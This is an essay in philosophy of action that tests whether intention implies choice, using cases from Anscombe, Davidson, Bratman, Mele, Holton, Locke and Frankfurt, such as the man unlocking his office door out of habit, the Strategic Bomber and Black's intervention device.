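# Does intention imply choice? Human agency compared with natural processes

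## What it means to ask whether intention implies choice

Intention is the state of being settled on doing something or bringing something about, which guides action and further planning. Choice is settling on one of two or more options. The two usually occur together. For example, most people would suppose that a man who intends to take the train has chosen it over the bus. Whether intention and choice must occur together is a question for the philosophy of action, which studies the difference between doing something and having something happen to you. The question also bears on the free will debate and the philosophy of biology, because people speak of intentions and choices even where it is doubtful that any exist.

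"She intends to leave", "evolution wants us to reproduce" and "the program chose this move" are all ordinary sentences that are easy to understand. The first attributes an intention to a person without mentioning a choice. The second attributes a want to a process that has no obvious mind, and the third attributes a choice to a machine without mentioning an intention. What might the woman have that evolution and the program lack?

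Her intention may involve several things. She has leaving in mind and is settled on it, so she looks up trains and turns down Friday's dinner. She can say why she is going. She may also have thought about staying and decided against it, though the sentence leaves that open. Evolution does not plan in this way, and most people who use the second sentence mean only that traits which helped earlier organisms to reproduce became common. The program is a harder case because it may compare many moves before it outputs one, which looks like having options and settling on one of them. We can't tell from the wording whether that is choosing in the sense in which she may have chosen to leave.

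Philosophers have long sorted such cases by the kind of activity involved. *Action*, by Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum, begins with fire, which is active with respect to the log it burns. Ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird act in a sense in which fire does not. People go to the store, protest an injustice or knit a sweater, and a tradition going back at least to Plato and Aristotle treats these activities as exercises of reason. Many things between the fire and the knitter are goal-directed, meaning that they tend towards a certain result and correct for disturbances, whether or not anything represents or wants that result. A thermostat is goal-directed in this sense, but few people think it intends a warm room.

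### Three uses of "intention"

Much of the later work builds on *Intention*, in which the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) distinguished three ways we speak of intention. People intend to do things in the future, as when the woman intends to leave on Friday. They do things intentionally, as when she slams the door on purpose. And they do one thing with the intention of doing another, as when she packs a bag with the intention of leaving.

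These can occur separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but hasn't yet opened the book. Philosophers call this pure intending. Someone else may doodle in a meeting intentionally but with no further intention. If a colleague asks why, she can truthfully answer "for no particular reason".

Intending is also different from wanting something very much. A woman who believes she has about a one-in-a-million chance of winning today's lottery may want to win more than she wants anything else. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* points out that few philosophers of action would say she intends to win, because intending seems to require some belief about one's chances that she lacks.

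Philosophers still disagree about a harder case, which Anscombe invented. A man pumps water into the cistern of a house because that is his job. He learns that the water is poisoned and goes on pumping, though he has no wish to harm anyone. According to the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he does not intend to poison them. Anscombe held that he does not poison them intentionally if he replies that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job, because this reply falls outside the range of answers by which she defined intentional action. The dispute is partly about a word, but it is a reason not to infer too quickly that he intended something from the fact that he did it intentionally. This matters here because the question about choice is primarily about intending.

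Philosophers also disagree about which of the three uses is basic. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection of papers mostly from the 1960s and 1970s, Donald Davidson (2001) recalls that he first took acting with an intention as basic and expected to explain intending easily in terms of it. He later found intending the hardest of the three to explain, and came to think the other two depend on it. Most philosophers since have followed him in regarding intending as a state of mind. Michael Bratman's planning theory, for example, treats intentions as parts of plans. A minority closer to Anscombe regards intending as an early phase of doing, so that a man who intends to visit the zoo next Thursday is already, in a weak sense, on his way there. This disagreement affects how one asks about choice. If intending is a state, one can ask how the man came to be in it, and whether he did so by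 choosing, but if it is the first part of an action, the question is about the whole action.

### One act under several descriptions

In Davidson's best-known example, a man comes home and flips a switch. He thereby turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. In Davidson's view, these are four descriptions of one action. The man's wanting to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the burglar. So the action is intentional under the description "turning on the light" but unintentional under the description "alerting the burglar". Anscombe's test gives the same result. If someone asks the man why he alerted the burglar, he can reject the question by saying he did not know he was doing that.

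Other philosophers, including Alvin Goldman, count two acts here and say that the first "generates" the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains that, on both views, alerting the burglar is still something the man did, because it either is identical with something he did intentionally or was generated by it. This is the usual way of distinguishing an agent, a being that can act, from things to which events merely happen.

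Choosing seems to depend on descriptions in the same way. The man may have chosen to turn on the light, but he did not choose to alert a burglar. Davidson also makes a point about wanting that bears on choice. A want is general, since any one of an indefinitely large number of actions would satisfy the man's wish to turn on the light. But the action itself happens at a precise moment and in a particular manner, with every detail fixed. So every intentional act has features that nobody intended or chose, such as the exact pressure of a finger on a switch. The claim that intention implies choice should not be taken to mean that the agent chose every feature of the act.

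Intention also needs to be distinguished from "intentionality", the philosophical term for the power of a mental state to be about something. A belief about dinosaurs has it, and so do hatred, hope and fear. The word comes from the Latin *tendere*, with the idea of the mind aiming at an object as a bow aims an arrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns against confusing it with intention in the ordinary sense. An intention to leave has intentionality because it is about leaving, but most states with intentionality are not intentions. Showing that an animal or a machine has states that are about food would therefore not show that it intends to get any. Daniel Dennett's phrase "the intentional stance" uses the broader sense and means explaining and predicting a thing by treating it as having beliefs and desires.

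### The standard theory of action

A person's arm may go up because he raises it or because someone tickles him in his sleep. The most widely held account of what makes the first an action is causal. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum illustrate it with Larry, who wants a haircut and believes he can get one by going to Gus the Barber. In the version that David Velleman labelled the standard story, the desire and the belief together cause an intention to go, and the intention causes the bodily movements that take Larry there. His going is an intentional action because it has these causes, provided that each produced its effect in the right way.

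In Davidson's original 1963 version, the desire and the belief, which together he called the primary reason, caused the action directly, without a separate intention. Later philosophers added intention, and Davidson himself came to agree that it could not be reduced to desire and belief. A man can want clean teeth, believe he must see a dentist to get them, and still stay home for years until he intends to go.

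Davidson argues that only causation can explain the difference between the reason someone acts on and a reason they merely have. Suppose that Larry went for the haircut, but also wanted a bottle of cream soda and believed that Gus sold it. Both pairs of desire and belief make sense of his trip, though he went only for the haircut. Some philosophers reject Davidson's argument. They hold that explanation by purposes is a basic kind of explanation, and that facts about what would have happened can show which reason someone acted on. For example, if Mary would not have eaten the asparagus had it been unhealthy, and would have eaten it even had it tasted bad, then she ate it for her health. More philosophers side with Davidson.

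Larry's story has no separate step for a choice. Someone who thinks intention implies choice can say that Larry chooses when his desire and belief give rise to the intention, but a doubter can reply that this might happen without his deciding anything. The standard theory is compatible with either view.

Davidson saw why the words "in the right way" are needed. He imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and danger. The climber knows that loosening his grip would achieve this, and the thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief cause the very movement they give him a reason to make, yet, in Davidson's words, "he never chose to loosen his hold, nor did he do it intentionally". Philosophers call this kind of route from mind to movement a deviant causal chain. Adding an intention does not solve the problem, since forming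 the intention to let go might unnerve the climber in the same way.

Philosophers have proposed many repairs. One requires the intention to be the immediate cause of the movement. Another, which goes back to Harry Frankfurt, requires the agent's attitude to keep guiding the movement while it happens. A related proposal is based on sensitivity to circumstances. A climber who lets go on purpose would move his hands differently if the rope turned out to be sticky, whereas the unnerved climber would not. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum report no agreed solution, and Davidson despaired of spelling one out. The guidance proposal at least identifies something plainly missing in the example, because the climber has lost control of his hands by the time they loosen. It also doesn't rely on the notion of choice, which is an advantage here because a repair that required the agent to choose the movement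 would settle by definition whether intentional action involves choice.

### Determinism and free choice

If desires and beliefs cause actions, then presumably something causes the desires and beliefs, and a reader may wonder whether anyone ever really has a choice. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If it is true, the laws and the state of the world a century before Larry's birth allowed only one future, which included his haircut. Determinism does not imply that anyone forced Larry to go or could have predicted that he would. The standard theory of action does not imply determinism, since a cause can make its effect likely without guaranteeing it.

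Compatibilism is the view that free choice can exist even if determinism is true, though a compatibilist need not accept determinism. For many compatibilists, Larry chooses freely if he acts on his own wants and beliefs, without coercion or compulsion, however he came to have those wants.

Incompatibilism holds that free choice cannot exist if determinism is true. A common argument is that if only one future was ever possible, Larry had no real alternative to going. Some incompatibilists accept determinism and conclude that nobody chooses freely. Others, the libertarians, hold that people do choose freely and that determinism is therefore false.

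All of this concerns free choice, so it has consequences for intention only if intention implies choice in some sense. If intending anything required real alternatives, and determinism removed all such alternatives, then nobody in a deterministic world would intend anything, even to get a haircut.

### Four claims in one sentence

"Intention implies choice" can express at least four different claims.

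- The decision claim: whoever has an intention formed it by an act of deciding. Deciding here means forming an intention when one was unsettled about what to do.
- The alternatives claim: whoever intends something could have done or intended otherwise.
- The capacity claim: only a being that is able to choose can have intentions.
- The chooser claim: if something exists for a purpose, then someone selected it by choosing it.

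"Choice" means an act of deciding in the decision claim and having options in the alternatives claim. The capacity claim requires only the ability to decide, which may go unused on a given occasion. In the chooser claim, someone other than the thing with the purpose does the choosing.

Davidson opens his essay on intending with a person who intends to build a squirrel house, although no decision, deliberation or reasoning led to the intention. If there are such people, the decision claim is false. The alternatives claim might still be true, since the person could perhaps have intended to build a birdhouse instead, or nothing. The capacity claim might also be true, since the person may make decisions about other things.

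In one imagined case, a mother sees her child fall into a pond, is briefly unsure what to do, and then decides to jump in. Her love for the child makes it impossible for her to do or intend anything else. She formed her intention by deciding, as the decision claim requires, and she is able to choose, as the capacity claim requires, but the alternatives claim is false of her. Whether such a person is possible is open to dispute. Maria Alvarez takes the power to act intentionally to be a two-way power, either to do a thing or not to do it, and anyone who agrees would have reason to question whether the mother could intentionally jump in if she were unable not to.

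Suppose that a cat stalking a bird intends to catch it, and that cats cannot decide anything in the sense just given. Then a being that cannot choose has an intention, so the capacity claim is false. The alternatives claim may still be true, because the cat might have gone after a different bird. Aristotle would have objected to this example. According to Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum, he granted that animals move voluntarily but held that only mature human beings act in the full sense, because he thought such action requires deliberation.

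The cat example also shows that these claims are not fully independent. If every intention came from an act of deciding, only beings able to decide could have intentions, so the decision claim implies the capacity claim. The capacity claim does not imply the decision claim, however. As the squirrel house example illustrates, a being may need the ability to decide in order to have any intentions and still have some that it never decided on.

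The chooser claim is about things that need not have minds. A heart exists to pump blood. If natural selection alone produced it and nobody chose it, the chooser claim is false, but the other three claims are unaffected because a heart intends nothing. A key exists to open a lock because a locksmith chose its shape. Even if everything with a purpose had such a maker, that would not settle whether the locksmith decided on each of his intentions, or whether he could have had different ones.

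## Opening a door out of habit: intentions formed without a decision

A man arrives at his office and unlocks the door, as he does every working day. He unlocks it on purpose, and he intends to. But it does not occur to him to do anything else, and he never makes up his mind to unlock it. If this description is right, he has an intention that he did not form by deciding, and the decision claim is false.

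The man is the American philosopher Alfred Mele, describing his own morning. Mele (2018), in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, treats deciding as a momentary mental action in which someone who was unsettled about what to do forms an intention. The reasoning beforehand may take a week, but it is not part of the deciding. People can decide to do something at once, such as answer a knock, or later, such as write a blurb for a friend's book tomorrow. Mele was not unsettled about what to do at his office door, so he had nothing to decide. He acquired the intention to unlock it passively, meaning only that he performed no action of forming it. This does not imply that he was passive in unlocking the door, and a passively acquired intention can lead to action as well as any other.

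Some researchers count an act as intentional only if the person initiates it without a cue, which would exclude many habitual acts. Mele thinks this is a technical use of "intentional". He and Thomas Nadelhoffer asked 202 online participants about Filomena, a driver who presses her gas pedal when the light turns green. About 97% agreed that she pressed it intentionally, and about 94% agreed that she intended to. The survey therefore supports the view that people can intend a routine response to a signal. Neither statement mentioned deciding, however, so the claim that no decision comes before the response still rests on our own sense of such cases.

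### Could the man have decided earlier, or not intend it at all?

*Free will debates*, a critique of the experimental literature, suggests that with habits people may have made the decision long before the act. A defender of the decision claim might therefore say that the man decided in his first week to keep his office locked. But that would have given him at most a general policy, and this morning he also has an intention to unlock the door now. The decision claim is about every intention, so it requires a decision for this one too. A weaker version would say that every intention results from some decision, however long ago, but I doubt this is true of all habits. Someone who always takes the same chair at the kitchen table may never have decided on it.

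The defender might instead deny that the man has an intention. According to Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt (2005), in *Changing circumstances disrupting habits*, repetition builds associations in memory between an act and where and when a person usually does it. These associations are separate from intentions and can make someone reach for the light switch on entering a dark room without deciding to. Habit can even make people act against their intentions. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) give the example of a professor who, perhaps thinking about his research, heads for the doorway he has used for years although he knows it is closed for renovations. In Romdenh-Romluc's *Force of Habit*, a daydreaming cyclist on her way to a picnic turns off towards work. If habit alone can produce these actions, it may also lead the man to unlock his office door without an intention to do so.

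Part of this disagreement is verbal. Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt describe intentions as "decisions to achieve particular outcomes", so in their usage nobody can have an intention without a decision. That definition can't be evidence that intentions require decisions. The examples also differ in that the professor changes course when he notices what he is doing and the cyclist turns back in annoyance, whereas Mele has no mistake to correct.

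Douskos (2017), in *Habit and Intention*, raises a harder problem. He accepts that people usually do habitual things, such as taking a walk before breakfast, intentionally and for reasons. Defenders of the standard theory of action, such as Randolph Clarke, explain this by an intention that does not come from conscious thought, much like Mele's passively acquired intention. Douskos argues that such intentions would still leave parts of habitual behaviour unexplained. If he is right, the man at the door may still have an intention, but it does not fully explain what he does.

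### Is deciding something we do?

Mele's distinction between forming and acquiring an intention assumes that deciding is an action. This fits common sense, since we hold people responsible for their decisions. But Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, raises a puzzle about what guides the act of deciding. One of his examples is the basketball player Magic Johnson, who decided not to take an open shot near the end of a game in the 1987 NBA finals. Four seconds later, closer to the basket, he took a hook shot. While shooting, Johnson had a definite idea of what he was trying to do, and this intention guided his movements. It is harder to say what guided him when he decided not to take the earlier shot.

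He may have intended to decide what to do, but that intention would not have directed him to one decision rather than another. He probably did not intend to decide not to shoot either, since he could simply have intended not to shoot. So it is unclear how he controlled what he decided when he decided it. Shepherd borrows the philosopher Jenann Ismael's comparison to trying to follow a path that your own footsteps are making. A desire to do whatever is best does not solve the problem, because it gives no guidance about what is best. Existing preferences are not a secure guide either, because deliberation can change them.

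Some philosophers have concluded that deciding is not an action. Galen Strawson holds that most decisions are a kind of rational reflex, which some people experience as action. Wayne Wu is open to the view that we control our deliberation but that the decision follows from it automatically.

Shepherd's own answer starts from skilled movement. In Clarke's example, Sue is dancing freely to the Grateful Dead and swivels her hips. She had not planned to swivel them just then, but she does so intentionally. Her intention to dance produces the swivel from movements she has practised, while she attends to the music and the other dancers. Shepherd thinks that deliberation is a similar skill, made up of mental operations such as imagining and comparing, and that forming an intention is another operation people know how to perform. Suppose Dave is deciding between skim and whole milk. He wants to lose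 weight but prefers whole milk on his cereal. If he remembers promising his wife that he would stop buying whole milk, his attention may turn to the skim, and he may recognise that it is time to settle on it. His intention to decide what to do then generates an intention to buy skim, whose content comes from what he has just recognised.

This tells us where the content of a decision comes from, but I'm not sure it would satisfy Strawson. He could reply that we don't recognise an option as the right one at will, and that this recognition now largely determines the decision. Shepherd replies that such critics already accept many intentional acts within deliberation, so they need a special reason to exclude its last step. Heeney (2024) raises a different problem in *Deciding Under a Description*. A wish or intention to decide may explain why someone decides at all, but it is hard to see how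 it could explain why she decides on a particular option for the reasons that favour it. Heeney argues that if we alter the account to fix this, it no longer fits people who decide without considering alternatives.

The decision claim is weak whether Strawson or Shepherd is right. If Strawson is right, people form few if any intentions by an act of deciding. If Shepherd is right, they form some that way, but he adds that people typically acquire intentions without any uncertainty to resolve. He also allows that a person may deliberate, judge one option best and thereby acquire the intention to take it, without any further act. So even someone who began by wondering what to do may not have decided in Mele's sense.

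The decision claim also leads to a regress on Mele's account of deciding, which holds that a decision is intentional partly because of an earlier intention to decide what to do. If the decision claim were true, the person must have formed that earlier intention by deciding, which would require a still earlier intention to decide, and so on without end. To stop the regress, at least one intention must arise without a decision, so those who accept Mele's account cannot also accept the decision claim. The argument does not work against those who, like Hugh McCann, think that a decision is intentional in itself and needs no prior intention.

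### Settled without having been unsettled

The word "settled" in the definition of intention may suggest that something was previously open. Michael Bratman's planning theory explains what being settled involves. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) starts from the observation that people often fix their plans in advance, which lets them coordinate what they do today with what they do tomorrow and with what other people do. Because intentions have this coordinating role, Bratman agrees with the later Davidson that they can't be reduced to desires and beliefs.

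On this theory an intention does several things that a desire does not. Someone who intends to go to a concert tonight normally stops deliberating about whether to go. An intention also disposes a person to work out the means, such as how to get to the track by nine if a runner intends to be there then. And it rules out plans that conflict with it. Bratman can reasonably want both to play basketball and to finish his paper today, knowing that he can't do both, but he would be irrational to intend both. He calls this requirement strong consistency, meaning that it should be possible for a person to carry out all of his intentions together if his beliefs are true. The requirement has a practical basis, since conflicting plans are no use for coordination.

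This describes what an intention does once a person has it, not how he came to have it. It seems that a person can be settled on doing something without having decided to do it, just as a stick can be straight without anyone having straightened it. The man at the office door appears to be an example. He is not deliberating about whether to go in. If the key were missing, he would think about how to get another, and he would not agree to meet a colleague across town at that moment.

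Bratman's own work suggests an objection. A skilled basketball player who intends to shoot a jump shot may know that he has to stop on his left foot to do it, but Bratman thinks he need not intend to stop on that foot, because his plans are less detailed than his skills. Perhaps the man at the door likewise intends only to get into his office, and turning the key is just part of how he does it. This may be correct, but it doesn't show that intention requires a decision, because on an ordinary Tuesday he probably didn't decide to go to his office either.

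Sudden acts are less clear. Bratman says that if someone unexpectedly threw him a ball and he reached up and caught it, he would catch it intentionally, but he is unsure whether he would have any intention in doing so. Aristotle had said that sudden acts are voluntary but not chosen. The door is a better example here because unlocking it, or at least getting in, is part of the man's plan for the day.

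Philosophers who deny that intending is a state would describe the man differently. *Disjunctivism about Intending* proposes that acting with an intention is, roughly, either doing the thing intentionally or failing in a certain way at doing it. On that view, the man may never have entered a state of intending to unlock his door, so there may be no such state for a decision to have produced.

It may still be true that being settled makes sense only for a being that can also be unsettled. A creature that never faced an open question would have no deliberation for its intentions to end. Shepherd quotes Gary Watson, who says that a human being who never made decisions would be an agent "only in a very truncated sense". But this is a reason to accept the capacity claim, and the man at the door is consistent with that claim because he is unsettled about many other things.

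### Choosing deaths without intending them

Bratman's theory also gives a reason to doubt the reverse inference, from choice to intention. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he imagines two wartime pilots. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school in order to kill the children there and so demoralise the enemy. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions factory, knowing that his bombs will also kill the children in the school next door. He takes this very seriously, and concludes that destroying the factory is worth it.

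Bratman argues that only Terror Bomber intends to kill the children, and he supports this with what each pilot goes on to do. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill them, for example by finding out when they will be at school, but Strategic Bomber does not. If each then considered a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, Terror Bomber would have to reject it because it would frustrate his plan, but Strategic Bomber would not have that reason to reject it. If the children moved to another building, Terror Bomber would change his target, whereas Strategic Bomber would still aim at the factory.

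But Strategic Bomber thinks the children's deaths matter, so he could not reasonably ignore them when deciding whether to bomb the factory. He compared a course of events in which the factory is destroyed and the children die with one in which neither happens. He therefore seems to have chosen the deaths along with the factory's destruction. If people intend whatever they choose, he intended to kill the children after all.

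Bratman accepts that the pilot, Strategic Bomber, chose the whole package, including the deaths, but denies that he intended every part of it. He explains that choice and intention must meet different demands. Someone who deliberates well has to consider all the important effects of each option. Intentions guide what he does and thinks next, and Strategic Bomber doesn't need to do anything further to make the deaths happen.

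I think Bratman is right to say that Strategic Bomber chose the deaths, though ordinary speech seems also to allow saying that he chose only to bomb the factory and merely accepted them. If choice is settling on one of several options, he settled on one that included the deaths when he had another that did not. The example does not show that someone could choose without intending anything, since Strategic Bomber plainly intends to destroy the factory. It also does not excuse him, because a person can be responsible for what he chooses as well as for what he intends.

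*Two Faces of Intention* gives a gentler example with the same structure. Bratman intends to run a marathon and believes that this will wear down his sneakers. He does not intend to wear them down, and one sign of this is that he is not disposed to look for ways to do so. But Bratman thinks that if the sneakers were a family heirloom and he were thinking about the damage as he ran, we would say he wore them down intentionally.

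### Two targets and one possible hit

The sneakers are a counterexample to what Bratman calls the Simple View, which says that to do something intentionally, a person must intend to do that very thing. His main argument against this view uses video games. In one version, he plays a difficult game in which he guides a missile towards a target. He doubts that he will succeed, but he hits the target through skill, in the way he was trying to, so he hits it intentionally. He then adds a second game and, being ambidextrous, plays one with each hand. He hits target 1, again intentionally, and misses target 2.

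Finally, the games are linked so that the machines shut down if both targets are about to be hit. He will get a reward for hitting either target, but he knows that he can't hit both. He decides to try for each, since this gives him a better chance of hitting one. Again he hits target 1 through skill.

1. He hits target 1 intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, he intended to hit target 1.
3. He tried for target 2 in the same way and with the same doubts, so he must have intended to hit target 2 as well.
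4. He knew that he could not hit both.
5. It is irrational to have intentions that one believes one can't carry out together.
6. So if the Simple View is true, he was irrational.
7. He was not irrational, because trying for both was a sensible way to pursue the reward. So the Simple View is false.

One could challenge the first step by saying that all he did intentionally was hit one of the two targets. Bratman agrees that this would be right if he had fired a single shot towards both. But in his case he was watching target 1 and adjusting his aim to it, and he stopped trying because he saw he had hit it. One could also challenge the fifth step, because he may have good practical reasons for the conflicting intentions. Bratman replies that he does not need those intentions to get the reward. He only has to try for each target, and he can intend to do that without intending to hit each.

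The philosopher Richard Holton has suggested that in such cases people have partial intentions, which need not all be consistent with each other. Someone faced with double doors that open only one way might push one side while pulling the other, with a partial intention to open them by pushing and another to open them by pulling. Ginet, reviewing Holton's 2009 book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, finds partial intentions unnecessary and says the person fully intends to push and pull at the same time and to open the doors by one or the other. This seems simpler, and it also fits the video games, where the player intends to try for both targets and to hit one of them.

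The player chose to play both games at once, but he would have been just as happy to hit target 2 as target 1. So he hit target 1 intentionally without having chosen it over target 2 or intended to hit it in particular.

Mele (2021) argues in *Deciding* that ordinary decisions are also counterexamples to the Simple View. Someone who decides to accept a job does so intentionally, but she need not have intended beforehand to decide to accept it. This feature of decisions generated Shepherd's puzzle about control. Pereboom makes a related observation in *Aspects of Agency*, a review of a book by Mele. When people settle something, they typically aim to settle whether an arm goes up, for instance, and not whether a decision occurs.

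### What choice is for

People can acquire intentions without deciding, and it would seem more efficient to do so whenever they can judge which option is best. Choice lets them form an intention when they can't, according to *Free Will V*, a set of lecture notes by Holton (2009). Often several options look good and people can't work out in the time available which is best, but they still have to do something.

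Holton thinks we need to choose only after the question of what to do has come up. With habitual acts it normally hasn't, so he agrees with Mele that people can act without choosing. He also uses this to stop a regress: if choosing is an act and every act required a choice, we would have to choose to choose, and so on. Holton replies that we perform some acts, including most acts of choosing, without choosing to perform them.

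In the simplest case, a shopper wants a tin of tomatoes and sees a row of tins that don't differ in any way she cares about. Philosophers call taking one of them "picking". Her desires and beliefs don't favour any particular tin, but after she has picked one, she intends to buy that one. Bratman mentions choices between equally attractive options when arguing that intentions are more than desires and beliefs. Mele counts picking as deciding, and laboratory attempts to time decisions rely on it heavily. Shepherd, more cautiously, thinks the shopper may be unsettled for an instant and then decide, but may also just acquire the intention to take a particular tin.

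Holton does not want all choice to resemble picking. In his view, we merely pick when we know that our process is effectively random, but more often we don't know whether it is. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people tended to judge that the right-most of several identical objects was the best. Holton suspects that they tended to choose the one on the right and then inferred that it must be better. Their process was no guide to quality, but experienced firefighters and nurses often choose well without knowing how. Holton's earlier paper *The Act of Choice* similarly says that in such cases the judgement about what is best often follows the choice.

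Vierkant (2017), in *Choice in a two systems world*, objects that Holton still gives picking too large a role. On Vierkant's reading, Holton makes choice an intentional act by treating it as arbitrary from the person's conscious point of view, though unconscious information makes it better than random. But one of Holton's main examples does not fit this account. A fireman in a house with a seemingly harmless fire feels strongly that he must get out, and the house collapses minutes after he leaves. He can't explain the feeling, but his decision to leave does not seem arbitrary to him. Vierkant also points out that if the options felt equal, choosing should be as easy as throwing dice, but many choices take considerable effort.

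Vierkant thinks the effort goes into managing our own thinking. We make ourselves concentrate on the question, and we stop ourselves from reopening it when further deliberation would be counterproductive. We do both intentionally, even if we can't form a judgement or an intention just by wanting to. He takes this idea from Pamela Hieronymi, who calls it managerial control.

Vierkant argues that a creature can manage its own thinking without having a concept of thinking. He cites experiments by David Smith and colleagues in which macaques had to classify a screen as dense or sparse, with the boundary at 1,500 pixels. Correct answers brought food and wrong answers brought a delay. A third button started a new trial with neither food nor delay. The macaques learned to use this button efficiently, which suggests that they could respond to their own uncertainty, although they probably lack any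 concept of a mental state. Peter Carruthers disputes that the macaques were thinking about their own minds. Vierkant also doubts that they were, but he believes his account needs only the ability to control one's thinking.

I think this explains why choosing is hard better than Holton's account does, but I'm less convinced that it describes choosing. A person can concentrate on a question and stop herself from reopening it, and we still might not be able to say which of these acts was the choice. The shopper has very little thinking to manage, yet she still takes one tin and leaves the others.

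## Staying in a locked room: intending what one could not avoid

The shopper could have taken a different tin. According to the alternatives claim, everyone who intends anything could likewise have done or intended otherwise. In *An Essay, Book II, Chapter XXI* (1689), John Locke describes a man who seems to be an exception. While the man is fast asleep, people carry him into a room and lock him in with someone he longs to see and talk to. He wakes up, is delighted with the company, and stays willingly.

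Locke thinks nobody will doubt that the man's stay is voluntary, although he is not at liberty to leave. Locke defines liberty as the power to do something or not do it, whichever one prefers. An act can be voluntary without that power, so the opposite of "voluntary" is "involuntary", not "necessary".

Locke doesn't mention whether the man knows that the door is locked, but this matters for intention. If he doesn't know, it is natural to say that he intends to stay. He will agree if his friend suggests supper in an hour, and he will drop any plan that would take him elsewhere, as Bratman expects of someone with an intention. If he does know, he can still be glad to be there, but an intention to stay would serve very little purpose, because he will be there whatever he plans. Locke also says that a paralysed man sits still voluntarily if he prefers it to moving. Few people would say that this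 man intends to sit still if he knows he can't move. "Voluntary" in Locke's sense is therefore closer to "preferred" than to "intended", and the man who is unaware of the lock is the better test of whether someone can intend what he could not avoid.

The man could not have left, but he could have decided to leave, walked to the door and tried the handle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) distinguishes staying in the room from deciding to stay, and notes that the lock makes only the staying unavoidable. The entry is about blame, but the distinction matters equally for intention. Locke's example refutes the view that people can intend only what they could have avoided. It doesn't refute the alternatives claim, because that claim also counts being able to intend otherwise, and the man could have intended to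 leave. This is true even if he never thought of leaving and made no decision to stay.

### Jones decides while Black waits

A counterexample to the alternatives claim needs someone who could not even have intended anything else. Frankfurt (1969) tried to describe such a person in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, though he was writing about responsibility rather than intention. He wanted to refute a principle that hardly any philosopher questioned at the time, that nobody is morally responsible for an act they could not have avoided. His case goes as follows.

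1. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, but would rather not reveal himself unless he has to.
2. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and watches for a sign of what Jones will decide. Perhaps Jones's face has always twitched when he was about to decide one way and never when he was about to decide the other way.
3. If Jones is going to decide against the action, Black will make him decide in favour of it and carry it out. He might use a threat, a potion or hypnosis, or manipulate Jones's brain directly.
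4. Jones decides in favour of the action for his own reasons and performs it. Black does nothing.

In a well-known version by John Martin Fischer, a neurosurgeon named Black has a device that will make Jones vote Republican if Jones shows any inclination to vote for the Democrat. Jones votes Republican on his own, and the device never activates.

Frankfurt argues that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there, because he would have made the same decision for the same reasons. Black's readiness to step in doesn't help explain what Jones did, so Frankfurt thinks it would be unreasonable to excuse Jones because of it. People do accept "I couldn't have done otherwise" as an excuse. According to Frankfurt, they accept it because they take the person to mean that he acted only because he couldn't do otherwise, and not because he really wanted to, which is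 not true of Jones.

The same reasoning applies to intention, although Frankfurt does not extend it that far. Jones considered his reasons and decided to vote Republican, and his intention guided him in the polling booth, whether or not Black was nearby. If Jones also could not have decided or intended anything else, the alternatives claim is false. He would have chosen in the sense of making a decision, but without the options he believed he had. Someone could accept this and still doubt that Jones deserves blame, so the argument about intention is in one respect easier to defend than Frankfurt's own.

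### Could Jones have wavered?

Some philosophers reply that Jones did have an alternative. Black doesn't intervene because he detects no inclination to vote for the Democrat, so Jones could at least have had that inclination. Fischer calls such small alternatives "flickers of freedom". This one gives little support to the alternatives claim. Having an inclination may not be something a person does, and in Frankfurt's illustration the sign of it is only a facial twitch. The fact that Jones's face might have moved differently doesn't imply that he could have intended something different.

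Naylor offers a better version, in which Jones could have refrained from voting Republican *on his own*. Had Black stepped in, Jones would have voted the same way but not by himself. Fischer answers that this alternative is not robust enough to matter. Jones would be Black's puppet in it, and it is hard to see how the possibility of becoming a puppet could make him responsible for what he actually did. Some defenders of the principle respond that the alternative doesn't have to be robust, because it may matter only as a sign that nothing determined Jones's decision. This reply is reasonable for responsibility but less helpful for intention. On Frankfurt's description, Jones would have intended to vote Republican whether or not Black intervened, and only the origin of the intention would have been different.

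Another reply relies on general abilities. The Encyclopedia describes Tim, who is stranded in the wilderness without a car. He still has the general ability to drive, though he can't drive now. Jones likewise keeps his general ability to decide in favour of the Democrat, because Black's device has not damaged him. The alternatives claim may require only this general ability, but then it hardly differs from the capacity claim, that only a being able to choose can have intentions, and it no longer implies that Jones had any other option that day.

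### What the sign tells Black

Robert Kane and David Widerker raised what many consider the most serious problem for Frankfurt. In Widerker's version, as Cain (2014) describes it in *The Kane-Widerker Objection to Frankfurt Examples*, Black wants Jones to decide to kill Smith and will intervene unless Jones blushes at a certain moment. Jones blushes, and shortly afterwards decides on his own to kill Smith.

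If the blush shows that conditions sufficient for Jones's decision are already in place, something determined the decision before he made it, and libertarians, who reject determinism, will deny that he is responsible. If it doesn't show this, Jones could have blushed and still decided to spare Smith, so he had an alternative. Either way, libertarians don't have to accept Frankfurt's example as a case of someone who is responsible but has no alternatives. Kane makes a similar point about timing. If nothing settles Jones's choice until he makes it, Black can't know what it will be until it is too late to intervene. If Black acts earlier to be safe, he is responsible for the outcome and Jones isn't.

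Fischer is willing to suppose that the sign determines the decision and that Jones is therefore not responsible. He argues that even then, Black's idle device can't be what excuses Jones, so the lack of alternatives it creates isn't either.

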